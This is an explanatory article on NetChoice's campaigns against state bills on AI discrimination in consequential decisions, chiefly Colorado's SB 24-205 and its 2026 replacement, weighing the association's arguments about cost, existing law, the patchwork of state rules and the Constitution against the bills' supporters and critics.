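# NetChoice's campaigns against state bills on algorithmic discrimination and high-risk AI

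## NetChoice and the bills it opposed

NetChoice is a trade association of internet and technology companies, based in Washington, D.C. It lobbies legislatures, testifies at hearings and sues states to block their internet laws. From 2024 on, it opposed bills in Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Colorado's bill, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024 and is the fullest example of the bills' shared design.

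### The association

NetChoice was founded in 2001 and first focused on barriers to online commerce, taking up artificial intelligence later. Its *About Us* page lists early work on internet sales taxes, spyware bills, age verification and a Supreme Court case about shipping wine across state lines. NetChoice's stated mission is to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression".

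Some of NetChoice's members build AI systems, and many more use them. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a suit against Nebraska over a social media law, names Meta, YouTube, TikTok, X, Snap, Reddit, Pinterest, Nextdoor and the blogging service Dreamwidth among the members. Issue One, a group that campaigns for stronger rules for technology companies, also counts Amazon and YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, as members in *Big tech spent record sums on lobbying last year*, its account of lobbying in 2024. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta develop large AI models, and X offers its users the chatbot Grok.

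Almost all of NetChoice's money comes from contributions, and its public tax returns do not name the contributors. ProPublica's summary of those returns, *Netchoice*, lists revenue of $3.2 million in 2020, $14.6 million in 2021, $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023. The rise began in 2021, when NetChoice first sued Florida and Texas over their content moderation laws, though the returns do not link the money to the lawsuits.

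NetChoice had revenue of $22.6 million and expenses of $21.5 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that republishes tax data. It had only 12 employees that year and contracted out most of its work, spending $6.4 million on lobbying fees and $5.9 million on legal fees. The largest contractor, Plus Communications, received $3.8 million for lobbying services, and three law firms received about $5.4 million in total. Issue One reports that NetChoice spent $677,500 on federal lobbying in the same year. The two lobbying figures follow different reporting rules, but the gap suggests that most of the lobbying money was spent outside Congress, most likely in state capitols. The tax return does not break down the total by state or bill, so NetChoice's spending against SB 24-205 or any of the other bills cannot be determined from it.

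NetChoice also funds other organisations. Its 2024 tax return lists 30 grants worth about $2.4 million, including $365,000 to the think tank TechFreedom, $125,000 to the Competitive Enterprise Institute and $30,000 to the American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among conservative state legislators. The largest grant, $580,000, went to Patriot Voices, a group that has opposed the federal Kids Online Safety Act. According to Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*, that was more than three-quarters of what Patriot Voices raised that year. Issue One objects that legislators may think such groups are independent. The return describes every grant as general support, so it is poor evidence of spending on AI bills in particular.

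Four people recur on NetChoice's AI filings: Steve DelBianco, president and chief executive; Amy Bos, vice president of government affairs; Bartlett Cleland, general counsel and director of strategic initiatives; and Patrick Hedger. As director of policy, Hedger (2025) answered a White House request for ideas on regulatory reform for AI in *Comment for the Record*. He also signed testimony in which NetChoice (2026) opposed SB 5, a later Connecticut bill on AI companions and automated hiring. The testimony includes a disclaimer, below the signature, that the association's views are not necessarily those of all its members. A NetChoice letter against a bill is therefore not proof that Google or Meta opposed it.

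NetChoice routinely testifies on bills. In mid-2025 its home page advertised 530 testimonies across the country, 17 ongoing lawsuits and two Supreme Court victories. If a bill passes anyway, NetChoice can ask the governor for a veto, either in its own letter or in a joint letter with other trade groups. In a recent New York case, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied the legislature unsuccessfully against an AI safety bill, and technology groups then urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

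NetChoice's lawsuits mostly concern speech. The Nebraska complaint challenges age checks, parental consent and parental monitoring on social media. In November 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a challenge to a law that makes websites display warnings written by the state. A duty to check a hiring tool for bias is rather different from these requirements. Even so, in its SB 5 testimony, NetChoice cited the permanent injunctions it had won in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio and told Connecticut's legislators that their bill carried the same litigation risk.

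### Which systems and decisions the bills covered

The bills applied to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. SB 24-205 defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their price and terms. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its use rather than how advanced its model was, so a simple scoring program could be high-risk if a bank used it to refuse loans.

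Suppose a hospital chain buys software to rank job applicants. The software company is the developer because it built the system, though a company that substantially modified someone else's system would also count as a developer. The hospital chain is the deployer because it uses the system to make decisions about people. The law can still apply if a recruiter chooses whom to interview. Colorado defined a substantial factor as any AI output that assisted in the decision and could alter its result, and a ranking that determines whose application the recruiter reads first would very likely qualify.

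SB 24-205 exempted systems that perform a narrow procedural task. It also exempted a list of ordinary tools, including spam filters, spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers, unless they made or substantially influenced a consequential decision. A chatbot that only answered questions was also exempt if its operator had a policy against discriminatory or harmful output.

The bills were meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. An example of differential treatment is software that marks down applicants for being over 50. Differential impact, which lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a rule or tool disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. If the hospital's software penalised gaps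 in employment, it could disadvantage women who had taken time out to raise children, even if it had no data on applicants' sex. Colorado's definition exempted companies that used a system to test for bias or to widen a pool of applicants.

### What developers and deployers had to do

Both companies owed a duty of reasonable care, which meant taking the precautions a careful company would take against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. As in negligence law, the attorney general would have to show that the company had been careless, not just that a discriminatory result had occurred. A company that carried out the law's specific duties gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

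For the developer, most of the specific duties concerned information. The software company had to tell the hospital chain:

- what the system was for, and which uses were harmful or inappropriate;
- what kinds of data had gone into training it, and what its known limitations were;
- how the company had tested it and what it had done about the risk of discrimination;
- how a person should monitor the system in use.

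The developer also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that a system had caused or probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

The hospital chain had more to do because it made the decisions about people. It needed a risk management programme, with standing policies and responsible staff for finding and reducing discrimination. SB 24-205 named two existing standards for such programmes, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Whether a programme was reasonable depended on the deployer's size and how it used the system.

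The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. The assessment had to cover what the deployer told the people affected and how it would watch for problems after launch. The deployer had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the system. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and met other conditions.

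### Notice, appeal and enforcement

The law would have required the hospital to tell an applicant, before deciding, that an AI system would make the decision or play a substantial part in it. If the hospital turned the applicant down, it would have had to explain the principal reasons, how far the system had contributed, what kind of data the system had used, and where the data came from. The applicant could then have corrected wrong personal data and appealed. The appeal would have had to include human review where technically feasible, unless delay could endanger someone's life or safety.

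Only the attorney general could enforce SB 24-205, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it, though existing civil rights law still applied. A violation counted as an unfair or deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general could also demand a company's documentation and write rules to implement the law. A company had a defence if it found and fixed the violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

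### How the states came to share a text

Much of this vocabulary is older than the bills. The European Union's AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems and places duties on "deployers". The phrase about legal or similarly significant effects comes from privacy law, where it identifies the automated decisions people may opt out of. Connecticut's privacy act already required companies to assess profiling that could create an unlawful disparate impact, as NetChoice pointed out in its testimony on SB 5.

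James Maroney in Connecticut, Robert Rodriguez in Colorado and Giovanni Capriglione in Texas had each sponsored their state's consumer privacy act before sponsoring AI bills. Maroney's SB 2 was before the Connecticut legislature in early 2024, some weeks before Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205, and the two bills share a good deal of wording. Maroney also led a working group in which legislators from many states compared approaches to AI. The group probably helped the text spread, but its influence on any particular clause is much harder to establish than the similarity between the bills.

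| Bill | Lead sponsor | Introduced | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | Sen. James Maroney (D) | February 2024 | Also dealt with deepfakes and AI workforce training |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Sen. Robert Rodriguez (D) | April 2024 | Covered any AI output that assisted in a decision and could alter its result |
| Texas HB 1709, the first filed TRAIGA | Rep. Giovanni Capriglione (R) | December 2024 | Banned some uses outright, such as social scoring, and set up a supervised testing programme |
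| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Sen. James Maroney (D) | January 2025 | Added duties for "integrators", which build another company's system into their own product |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Del. Michelle Lopes Maldonado (D) | January 2025 | Covered AI output only where it was the "principal basis" for a decision |

TRAIGA stands for the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The Colorado and Virginia tests differ more than they appear to. If the hospital's recruiter gave the software's ranking the same weight as an interview and references, Colorado's law would probably have applied and Virginia's bill probably would not have.

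Because of differences like these, the industry calls state AI laws a "patchwork" of varying definitions and duties. It prefers preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which NetChoice (2026) urged again in comments to the Federal Trade Commission in July. In early 2025 the word "patchwork" only partly fit these bills, because their sponsors had started from common definitions. It fits the later laws better. Texas rewrote TRAIGA as a much narrower bill, HB 149, and Colorado's 2026 replacement for SB 24-205 uses the term "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) instead of "high-risk AI system".

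## NetChoice's arguments and the case for the bills

NetChoice points out that discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was illegal long before companies used AI for these decisions. If a bank refuses loans because of race, its customers and regulators can already sue, whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. NetChoice argues that the bills added paperwork for conduct the law already covered, that small companies could not absorb the cost as large ones could, and that the details would differ from state to state. It made this case most fully in 2026, in testimony and a veto request against Connecticut's SB 5, so some of the wording concerns provisions that the earlier bills lacked.

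Supporters of the bills agree that the discrimination is already illegal, but they argue that a rejected applicant rarely learns that software scored her, let alone how it scored everyone else, so she has little reason to sue and little evidence if she does. A company that never tests its software may not know that it discriminates. The bills would have required companies to check for discrimination before relying on a system and to tell people when they used one.

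### Whether existing law is enough

In its letter asking Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, NetChoice (2026) argued that existing laws already apply to AI. It cited Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and federal laws on disability, age, housing and health care. It also cited Connecticut's own discrimination, consumer protection and privacy laws. In earlier testimony, NetChoice quoted an advisory in which Connecticut's attorney general confirmed that the state's discrimination laws cover AI in hiring, housing, insurance and lending. The advisory is good evidence that the state laws apply, since the attorney general enforces many of them.

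NetChoice's allies took slightly different positions. In a joint letter on SB 24-205 that Steve DelBianco signed for NetChoice, Caldara, Chilson and colleagues (2025) wrote that current law protects consumers "in most cases", which allows for exceptions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Tech-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act* (2025), a bill that did not pass, would have repealed SB 24-205 and declared that existing prohibitions apply whatever technology a company uses. Marshall (2024), writing for the industry group Chamber of Progress, wanted Colorado to strengthen its civil rights statutes instead, a proposal that does not appear in NetChoice's SB 5 letter.

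The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, gave the main reply in its testimony supporting Connecticut's 2025 bill. EPIC (2025) told legislators that residents "have no way to know whether companies are using AI" in decisions about their jobs, homes or health care.

Suppose the hospital chain's ranking software passes 120 of 200 men (60%) and 60 of 200 women (30%) on to a recruiter. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the software would have to pass 96 of the women (48%).

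A low ratio does not settle whether the hospital broke the law. Under Title VII, a rejected woman would first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), within 300 days in a state such as Colorado that has its own agency. If the case went to court, it would proceed in three steps:

1. She would have to show that a particular practice, such as a penalty for gaps in employment, caused the disparity.
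2. The hospital could answer that the practice was job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. She could still win by identifying an equally useful, less discriminatory method that the hospital had refused to adopt.

A court could then order the hospital to change its software, hire her or give her back pay. But she would first have to suspect the software, and the pass rates are in the hospital's files.

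SB 24-205 would have applied earlier, requiring the developer's disclosures, the hospital's impact assessment and the notice to applicants before any rejection. If the software had marked the woman down for a career break, she could have learned this from the hospital's explanation and appealed to a person. A public interest coalition that presented its views to Colorado's legislators singled out these advance notices, assessments and appeals as the law's merits.

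The law had limits too. It set no minimum ratio, gave the woman no right to sue, and did not require the hospital to show her its pass rates, so she might never have seen the figure of 0.5. Title VII can also act before any harm occurs, because the threat of a lawsuit gives employers a reason to test their tools. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed age discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, a private lawsuit about hiring software, to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Existing law can therefore apply to an AI vendor, though the case began with an applicant who had suspected the software.

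Federal enforcement has weakened since the first of these bills. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money. Title VII did not change and applicants can still sue, but without the help of investigators who can obtain an employer's hiring data. In its testimony, NetChoice quoted the attorney general's point that federal discrimination law survived "the recent rescission of certain federal guidance regarding AI". That is correct, but without EEOC enforcement of disparate-impact claims, federal law is a weaker substitute for a state law than it was in 2024.

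NetChoice pointed out that Connecticut's privacy act lets people correct their data and opt out of some automated profiling. But the act is a poor substitute in hiring, because its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context.

NetChoice also argues that a badly written law could increase discrimination. SB 5 provided that using an AI tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination claim. NetChoice predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would read this to mean that employers could not cite validated, audited tools as evidence of good faith. It said employers would then abandon the tools and return to "subjective human screening that has well-documented disparate impacts". Studies in which researchers sent employers matched fictitious résumés have repeatedly found racial discrimination, which supports the concern about human screening. But NetChoice's letter contains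 no data to support the prediction that employers would abandon the tools. The argument is also much weaker against SB 24-205, which includes a presumption of reasonable care and an exemption for bias testing.

### Cost and the "European" model

NetChoice argues in its SB 5 letter, without giving figures, that large technology companies can afford lawyers to follow 50 state regimes but small Connecticut businesses cannot. Other opponents gave cost estimates, but the origin of the best-known one, for Virginia's HB 2094, is unclear.

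After Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed that bill in March 2025, the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2025) reported that it would have cost AI developers "nearly $30 million", attributing the figure to unnamed "industry analysts". National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) repeated the figure as fact, without a source. Days before the veto, Chamber of Progress's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, had put the cost at $290 million, almost ten times as much, in an opinion article, Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025). He cited his own organisation's analysis, which the trade publication CIO Dive dates to February 2025.

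Kovacevich does not explain how many companies the analysis counted or what each would have had to spend. The smaller figure may be the larger one with a misplaced decimal point, or it may be a separate estimate. Without a stated method, neither figure is usable evidence of what HB 2094 would have cost. Virginia's officials had estimated only the cost to the state. *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, reports that three enforcement staff would have cost $425,475 a year and that no agency had studied the cost to business.

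The Colorado estimates do have a published method, but it assumes how much the law would raise costs. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group that favours free enterprise, used an economic model to estimate the effect of a 1% rise in production costs in six industries, including finance, health care and housing. The result was a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030. The institute called the 1% rise a minimal burden, but 1% of everything a hospital chain spends would be a lot to pay for assessing a few pieces of software. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, then used the same approach to warn of 92,000 lost jobs nationwide, so the national figure does not independently support the Colorado one.

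Small deployers would still have faced real costs, as a comparison with European law shows. In its Virginia veto request, NetChoice called HB 2094 "a restrictive regulatory model found in the European Union". Laura Caroli's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the bill did share concepts with the EU's AI Act, including four identical exclusions from the high-risk category and similar rules on labelling AI-generated content, but that its obligations were very different.

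| | Virginia HB 2094 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 6,000 words | Almost 90,000 words |
| What had to comply | The company | The company and each high-risk system |
| Main duties on developers | 2 | 10, plus 9 technical requirements for each system |
| Main duties on deployers | 3 | 4 |
| Top fine | $10,000 per violation | €15 million for breaches of high-risk duties |

CSIS concluded that Virginia's HB 2094 was far friendlier to industry than the European law. A company that built ten high-risk systems in Europe would have to make all ten meet technical standards in areas such as accuracy, security and record-keeping, while in Virginia it would have had one set of duties as a developer. HB 2094 also excluded 19 kinds of system by default, and a company could have satisfied most of its duties by following an industry standard.

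Two of Caroli's criticisms nevertheless support NetChoice's concern about small businesses. Virginia and Colorado based their definitions of AI on the international one but left out a phrase about autonomy, so their texts could cover simple, decades-old software. Virginia also placed more duties on deployers than on developers, although many deployers are schools and small firms. Caroli gave the example of a public school trying to implement a highly technical 50-page standard.

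### The patchwork and the wait for Congress

NetChoice wants states to wait for a national standard. In a letter to Lamont, it said companies would have to follow Connecticut's rules for advanced models, Colorado's rules for high-risk systems, Texas's bans on certain uses and California's labelling requirements all at once, and that many of these obligations "directly conflict with one another". The letter gives no example of a company that would have to break one state's law to obey another's. The four laws it lists mostly regulate different things, so they add to a company's work without contradicting each other. A company selling hiring software nationally would still have to pay to track several definitions and write several notices.

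NetChoice's other reason for waiting was an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and called for a federal framework that would override conflicting state rules. Overriding state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule made under one, or a court ruling against the state, so the order could not do it alone. Congress had been reluctant to override state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

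*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in early December 2026, described three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI models. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. A state that had followed NetChoice's advice since 2024 would therefore have no federal substitute for the duties in SB 24-205. NetChoice's warning that companies might spend money complying with rules that soon disappear has proved more accurate, though in Colorado the legislature itself replaced them.

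### Constitutional objections

NetChoice's free speech argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. When the AI company xAI sued Colorado over SB 24-205, NetChoice issued a supporting statement arguing that every stage of AI development involves "subjective, protected editorial judgments" and that Colorado was forcing developers to adopt the state's views on fairness.

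The Court vacated both lower-court judgments, including one that NetChoice had won against Florida, because neither court had considered the full range of the laws' applications. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, as Facebook does in its News Feed. She did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it leaves the judgement to an AI tool. The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's output or a company's use of that output to choose employees.

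Scoring an applicant is arguably speech, because a score conveys an opinion. The Supreme Court has treated credit reports as speech with limited protection. But federal law has regulated the accuracy of those reports since 1970, and Title VII restricts what an employer may do with any opinion about an applicant's race or sex. The hospital uses its ranking to decide who gets an interview and does not publish it for readers. A duty to prevent discrimination in that decision looks much more like ordinary civil rights law than like Texas's rules for Facebook. NetChoice would have a better case if a state used such a law to control what a general-purpose chatbot tells its users.

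NetChoice would also have a better case against the required reports. In another of its lawsuits, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held in 2024 that California probably could not make websites report on the risk of children seeing harmful content. Colorado's SB 24-205 also required companies to describe risks, partly in public. But California had asked companies to judge lawful content, whereas Colorado asked about unlawful discrimination in their own decisions. States also have more freedom to make companies disclose plain facts about a commercial service, and a notice that software will rank an application is close to that kind of disclosure.

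NetChoice argues that these laws are too vague for companies to know in advance what they forbid. It told legislators that the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in SB 5 was too vague a standard for due process. That phrase governed what a chatbot might say to a child, and courts demand more precision from laws that restrict speech. But SB 24-205 used similar words to describe a company's duty of care, as negligence law has long done, and Colorado named two risk frameworks that a company could follow. Texas's HB 149 set a narrower standard, based largely on intent, and NetChoice also objected that its definition of intent was unclear.

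NetChoice's last constitutional claim was that SB 24-205 violated the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it excessively. It argued that the bill reached developers with no presence in Colorado if their systems affected "a single Colorado resident". SB 24-205 defined a developer as someone doing business in Colorado, which requires more than an effect on one resident, though not an office in the state.

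*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the claim hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures, and most of the farms were in other states. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a state law is not automatically invalid just because it controls conduct elsewhere. Colorado's law, like California's, applied equally to local and outside companies. The justices disagreed about how to weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits, but most kept some form of that test. NetChoice could therefore still argue that the burden was excessive, but it would need better evidence of cost than the Virginia and Colorado estimates.

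### Critics who thought the bills too weak

Some consumer groups opposed HB 2094 because it would have done too little. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked Virginia's senators to reject it unless they amended it, and Consumer Reports took the same position. In the letter to the senators, EPIC (2025) objected to several provisions:

- The definition of a consumer excluded people in a "commercial or employment context", which could have left out the very workers whom the rules on hiring were supposed to protect.
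- A company could refuse an appeal if it thought an appeal was not in the person's best interest.
- A company could withhold trade secrets even from the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law.
- The presumption of reasonable care could shield a company whose system had discriminated.

The groups also wanted a direct ban on discriminatory AI tools and a right for injured people to sue.

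Their most serious complaint was that companies could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. In its Connecticut testimony, EPIC warned that a company could call résumé screening a "narrow procedural task" and exempt itself. It could also have a recruiter approve every recommendation from the software and then deny that the software was a substantial factor in the decision. New York City offers some evidence for this concern. The city requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring tools, but researchers who examined 391 employers found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audits or notices. The researchers attributed this partly to definitions that let employers judge for themselves whether they were covered.

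EPIC supported Connecticut's SB 2, with amendments, because that bill gave people more rights to notice, explanation and correction. Businesses were also divided. In *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, Andrews reported that Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended HB 2094. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of generative AI, also supported it, although it thought the bill might put too many duties on deployers.

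NetChoice called HB 2094 restrictive, while EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) described it as "almost meaningless in practice". Both criticisms could be true, but for different companies. A cautious hospital would probably have assumed that the law covered its software and paid for the assessments, while a less careful one could have classified the same software as a procedural tool and done nothing until the attorney general asked.

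## Colorado: enactment, delay and replacement

SB 24-205 never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025. A much narrower law, SB 26-189, replaced it in May 2026, about seven weeks before it was due to take effect. NetChoice's first known action on SB 24-205 was a joint letter in August 2025, though other trade associations had opposed it from the beginning.

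### Spring 2024: the bill passes

Industry groups had only a few weeks to respond to the bill. In mid-April, Chamber of Progress (2024) asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose it. Nine days later, BSA (2024), which represents business software companies, asked the same committee to bring the bill closer to Connecticut's SB 2.

Seventeen witnesses spoke when a House committee heard the bill on May 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). Only one supported it as written. Eleven asked for amendments, among them the technology trade group TechNet, the state's bankers and hospitals, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the governor's technology office. The four opponents included the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado AFL-CIO, which is the state's labour federation, and a representative of the Alphabet Workers Union.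 The committee approved the bill 7 to 4.

NetChoice was not among the witnesses. The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill* does not mention it either, and attributes the veto requests to Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that nobody had checked existing law for gaps before writing a new law.

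At the time, NetChoice was working on a different Colorado bill, SB 24-158. On April 30, its general counsel asked a House committee to reject age checks on social media (Szabo, 2024, *Colorado SB 24-158 Letter of Opposition*). No NetChoice testimony or veto request on SB 24-205 from that spring has come to light. It could have lobbied privately or through its members, but there is no evidence that it did.

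### A reluctant signature and a failed revision

Polis signed the bill on May 17 with a statement that Richards (2024) of the US Chamber said "sounded more like a veto". Polis objected that the law regulated the results of using an AI system whether or not a company intended to discriminate, although disparate-impact law had done much the same for decades. A week later, in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a group of trade associations thanked him for his concerns and said most of their own had not been addressed.

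In June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise the law before it took effect in February 2026. A state task force then spent about a year looking for a compromise. Chamber of Progress asked the task force to recommend at least a delay.

Rodriguez introduced his revision, SB 25-318, near the end of the 2025 session. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called it inadequate and recommended postponing the 2024 law by a year. He thought that deployers should perhaps only have to disclose that they used AI, that developers should do any impact assessments, and that start-ups should be exempt. He also warned that his department would struggle to enforce duties on so many kinds of deployer.

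Axios' *Colorado governor aligns with Big Tech* (2025) reported that Polis had concerns about SB 25-318 too, and that the bill died within days of its introduction. A last attempt to postpone the law failed when Representative Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, filibustered it. NetChoice's only known appeal to Polis that year was a request that he veto SB 25-086, another social media bill, which he did.

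### The August 2025 letter

Polis called a special session for August 2025, mainly to fix the state budget, and put the AI law on its agenda. On August 21, the day the session opened, Steve DelBianco signed on behalf of NetChoice a joint letter from TechFreedom, *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025).

The letter's 20 signers included the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, and four small companies or their executives. Most of the rest were free-market organisations, including TechFreedom, the R Street Institute, the Abundance Institute, ALEC Action and Colorado's Independence Institute. Several were based as far away as Maine, Ohio and Florida. Some had financial ties to NetChoice, whose 2024 grant recipients included TechFreedom and ALEC Action's sister organisation, the American Legislative Exchange Council.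 The grants make the signers a less independent group than the list suggests, but do not prove that NetChoice organised the letter.

The signers wanted the law paused until August 2027, not repealed, so that legislators could debate it in a full session and the attorney general could write detailed rules. They pointed out that the state's task force had found the terms "consequential decision" and "substantial factor" unclear. They also argued that the law would create repeated paperwork for low-risk tools, raise costs for small and mid-sized companies and affect businesses outside Colorado. In the meantime, they proposed narrowing the law's scope and adding safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions.

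### How the special session ended in a delay

Legislators introduced four competing bills. One would have repealed the law and restated existing discrimination law, another would have reduced the law to little more than minimal disclosure, and a third would have limited it to employment and public safety. Rodriguez's bill, SB25B-004, would have replaced the law with a shorter set of disclosure duties and consumer rights.

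More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis quoted in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. Amazon, a NetChoice member, hired several. Simon treats all 150 as the industry's lobbyists, but the analysis counted those who wanted to shape the bill, and not all of them necessarily opposed it.

By the night of Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez believed he had a deal. He had dropped a requirement that deployers give a rejected person a list of the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. He had also offered to postpone the law by three months.

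The deal failed over who would pay if an AI system discriminated. SB25B-004 made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so either could be held fully liable for a violation involving both. If the hospital chain's ranking software discriminated against women, the software company could bear the whole cost even though the hospital chain had chosen whom to reject. The bill at first protected companies in some circumstances, but Rodriguez removed those protections during the Senate debate. He later withdrew the liability provision, but too late to save the agreement.

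On Monday, Rodriguez replaced the text of his bill with a delay of the AI law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Wilson reports in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* that Rodriguez blamed the technology industry for abandoning a compromise that consumer groups, educators, unions and other businesses had accepted. BSA said publicly that the proposed deal "fell short". Neither Wilson nor Simon mentions NetChoice in the negotiations. The House passed the delay 48 to 14, and the Senate passed it 29 to 3.

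NetChoice and its co-signers had asked for a delay of about eighteen months and got five, two more than Rodriguez had already offered. The legislature replaced the law the following May, although Simon had concluded that it had proved resilient and that wholesale changes would soon be "practically impossible".

### The working group and the xAI lawsuit

On the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Polis convened a working group to draft a new bill. Its meetings were not fully public. Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* identifies two members, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative. No full roster has been found, so it is unclear whether NetChoice or any of its member companies took part. NetChoice's known testimony in Colorado that March was about algorithmic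 pricing and opposed HB 26-1210 (NetChoice, 2026).

The group published its draft in March 2026. On April 9, the AI company xAI sued to block SB 24-205, and later that month the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The motion was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law. NetChoice praised the lawsuit but was not a party to it.

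Weiser did not fight over immediate enforcement and joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, because the legislature might soon replace the law. The resulting order of April 27 barred Colorado from penalising any violation that occurred before the court ruled on a future request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

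### What replaced the law

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, eleven months after the 2024 law's original start date. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new law's main provisions, which differ from those of the 2024 law.

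| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management programme and impact assessments | Most deployers | Dropped |
| Information from developer to deployer | Required | Kept, including intended uses, kinds of training data and limitations |
| Notice that a company uses the system | Required | Kept, though a prominent public notice can be enough |
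| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Correction of data and human review | Required, with exceptions | Kept, on request |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Kept |
| Chance to fix a violation before the attorney general sues | No general right | Added: 60 days, until 2030 |
| Division of fault in lawsuits under existing discrimination law | Not covered | Added |

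Under the new law, if a hospital's software ranks an applicant low and the hospital rejects her, she can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The law does not require anyone to test the software for bias first.

The new law covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It no longer covers decisions about legal services. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. Small deployers therefore gained less than the shorter text suggests, since many were already exempt from the assessments.

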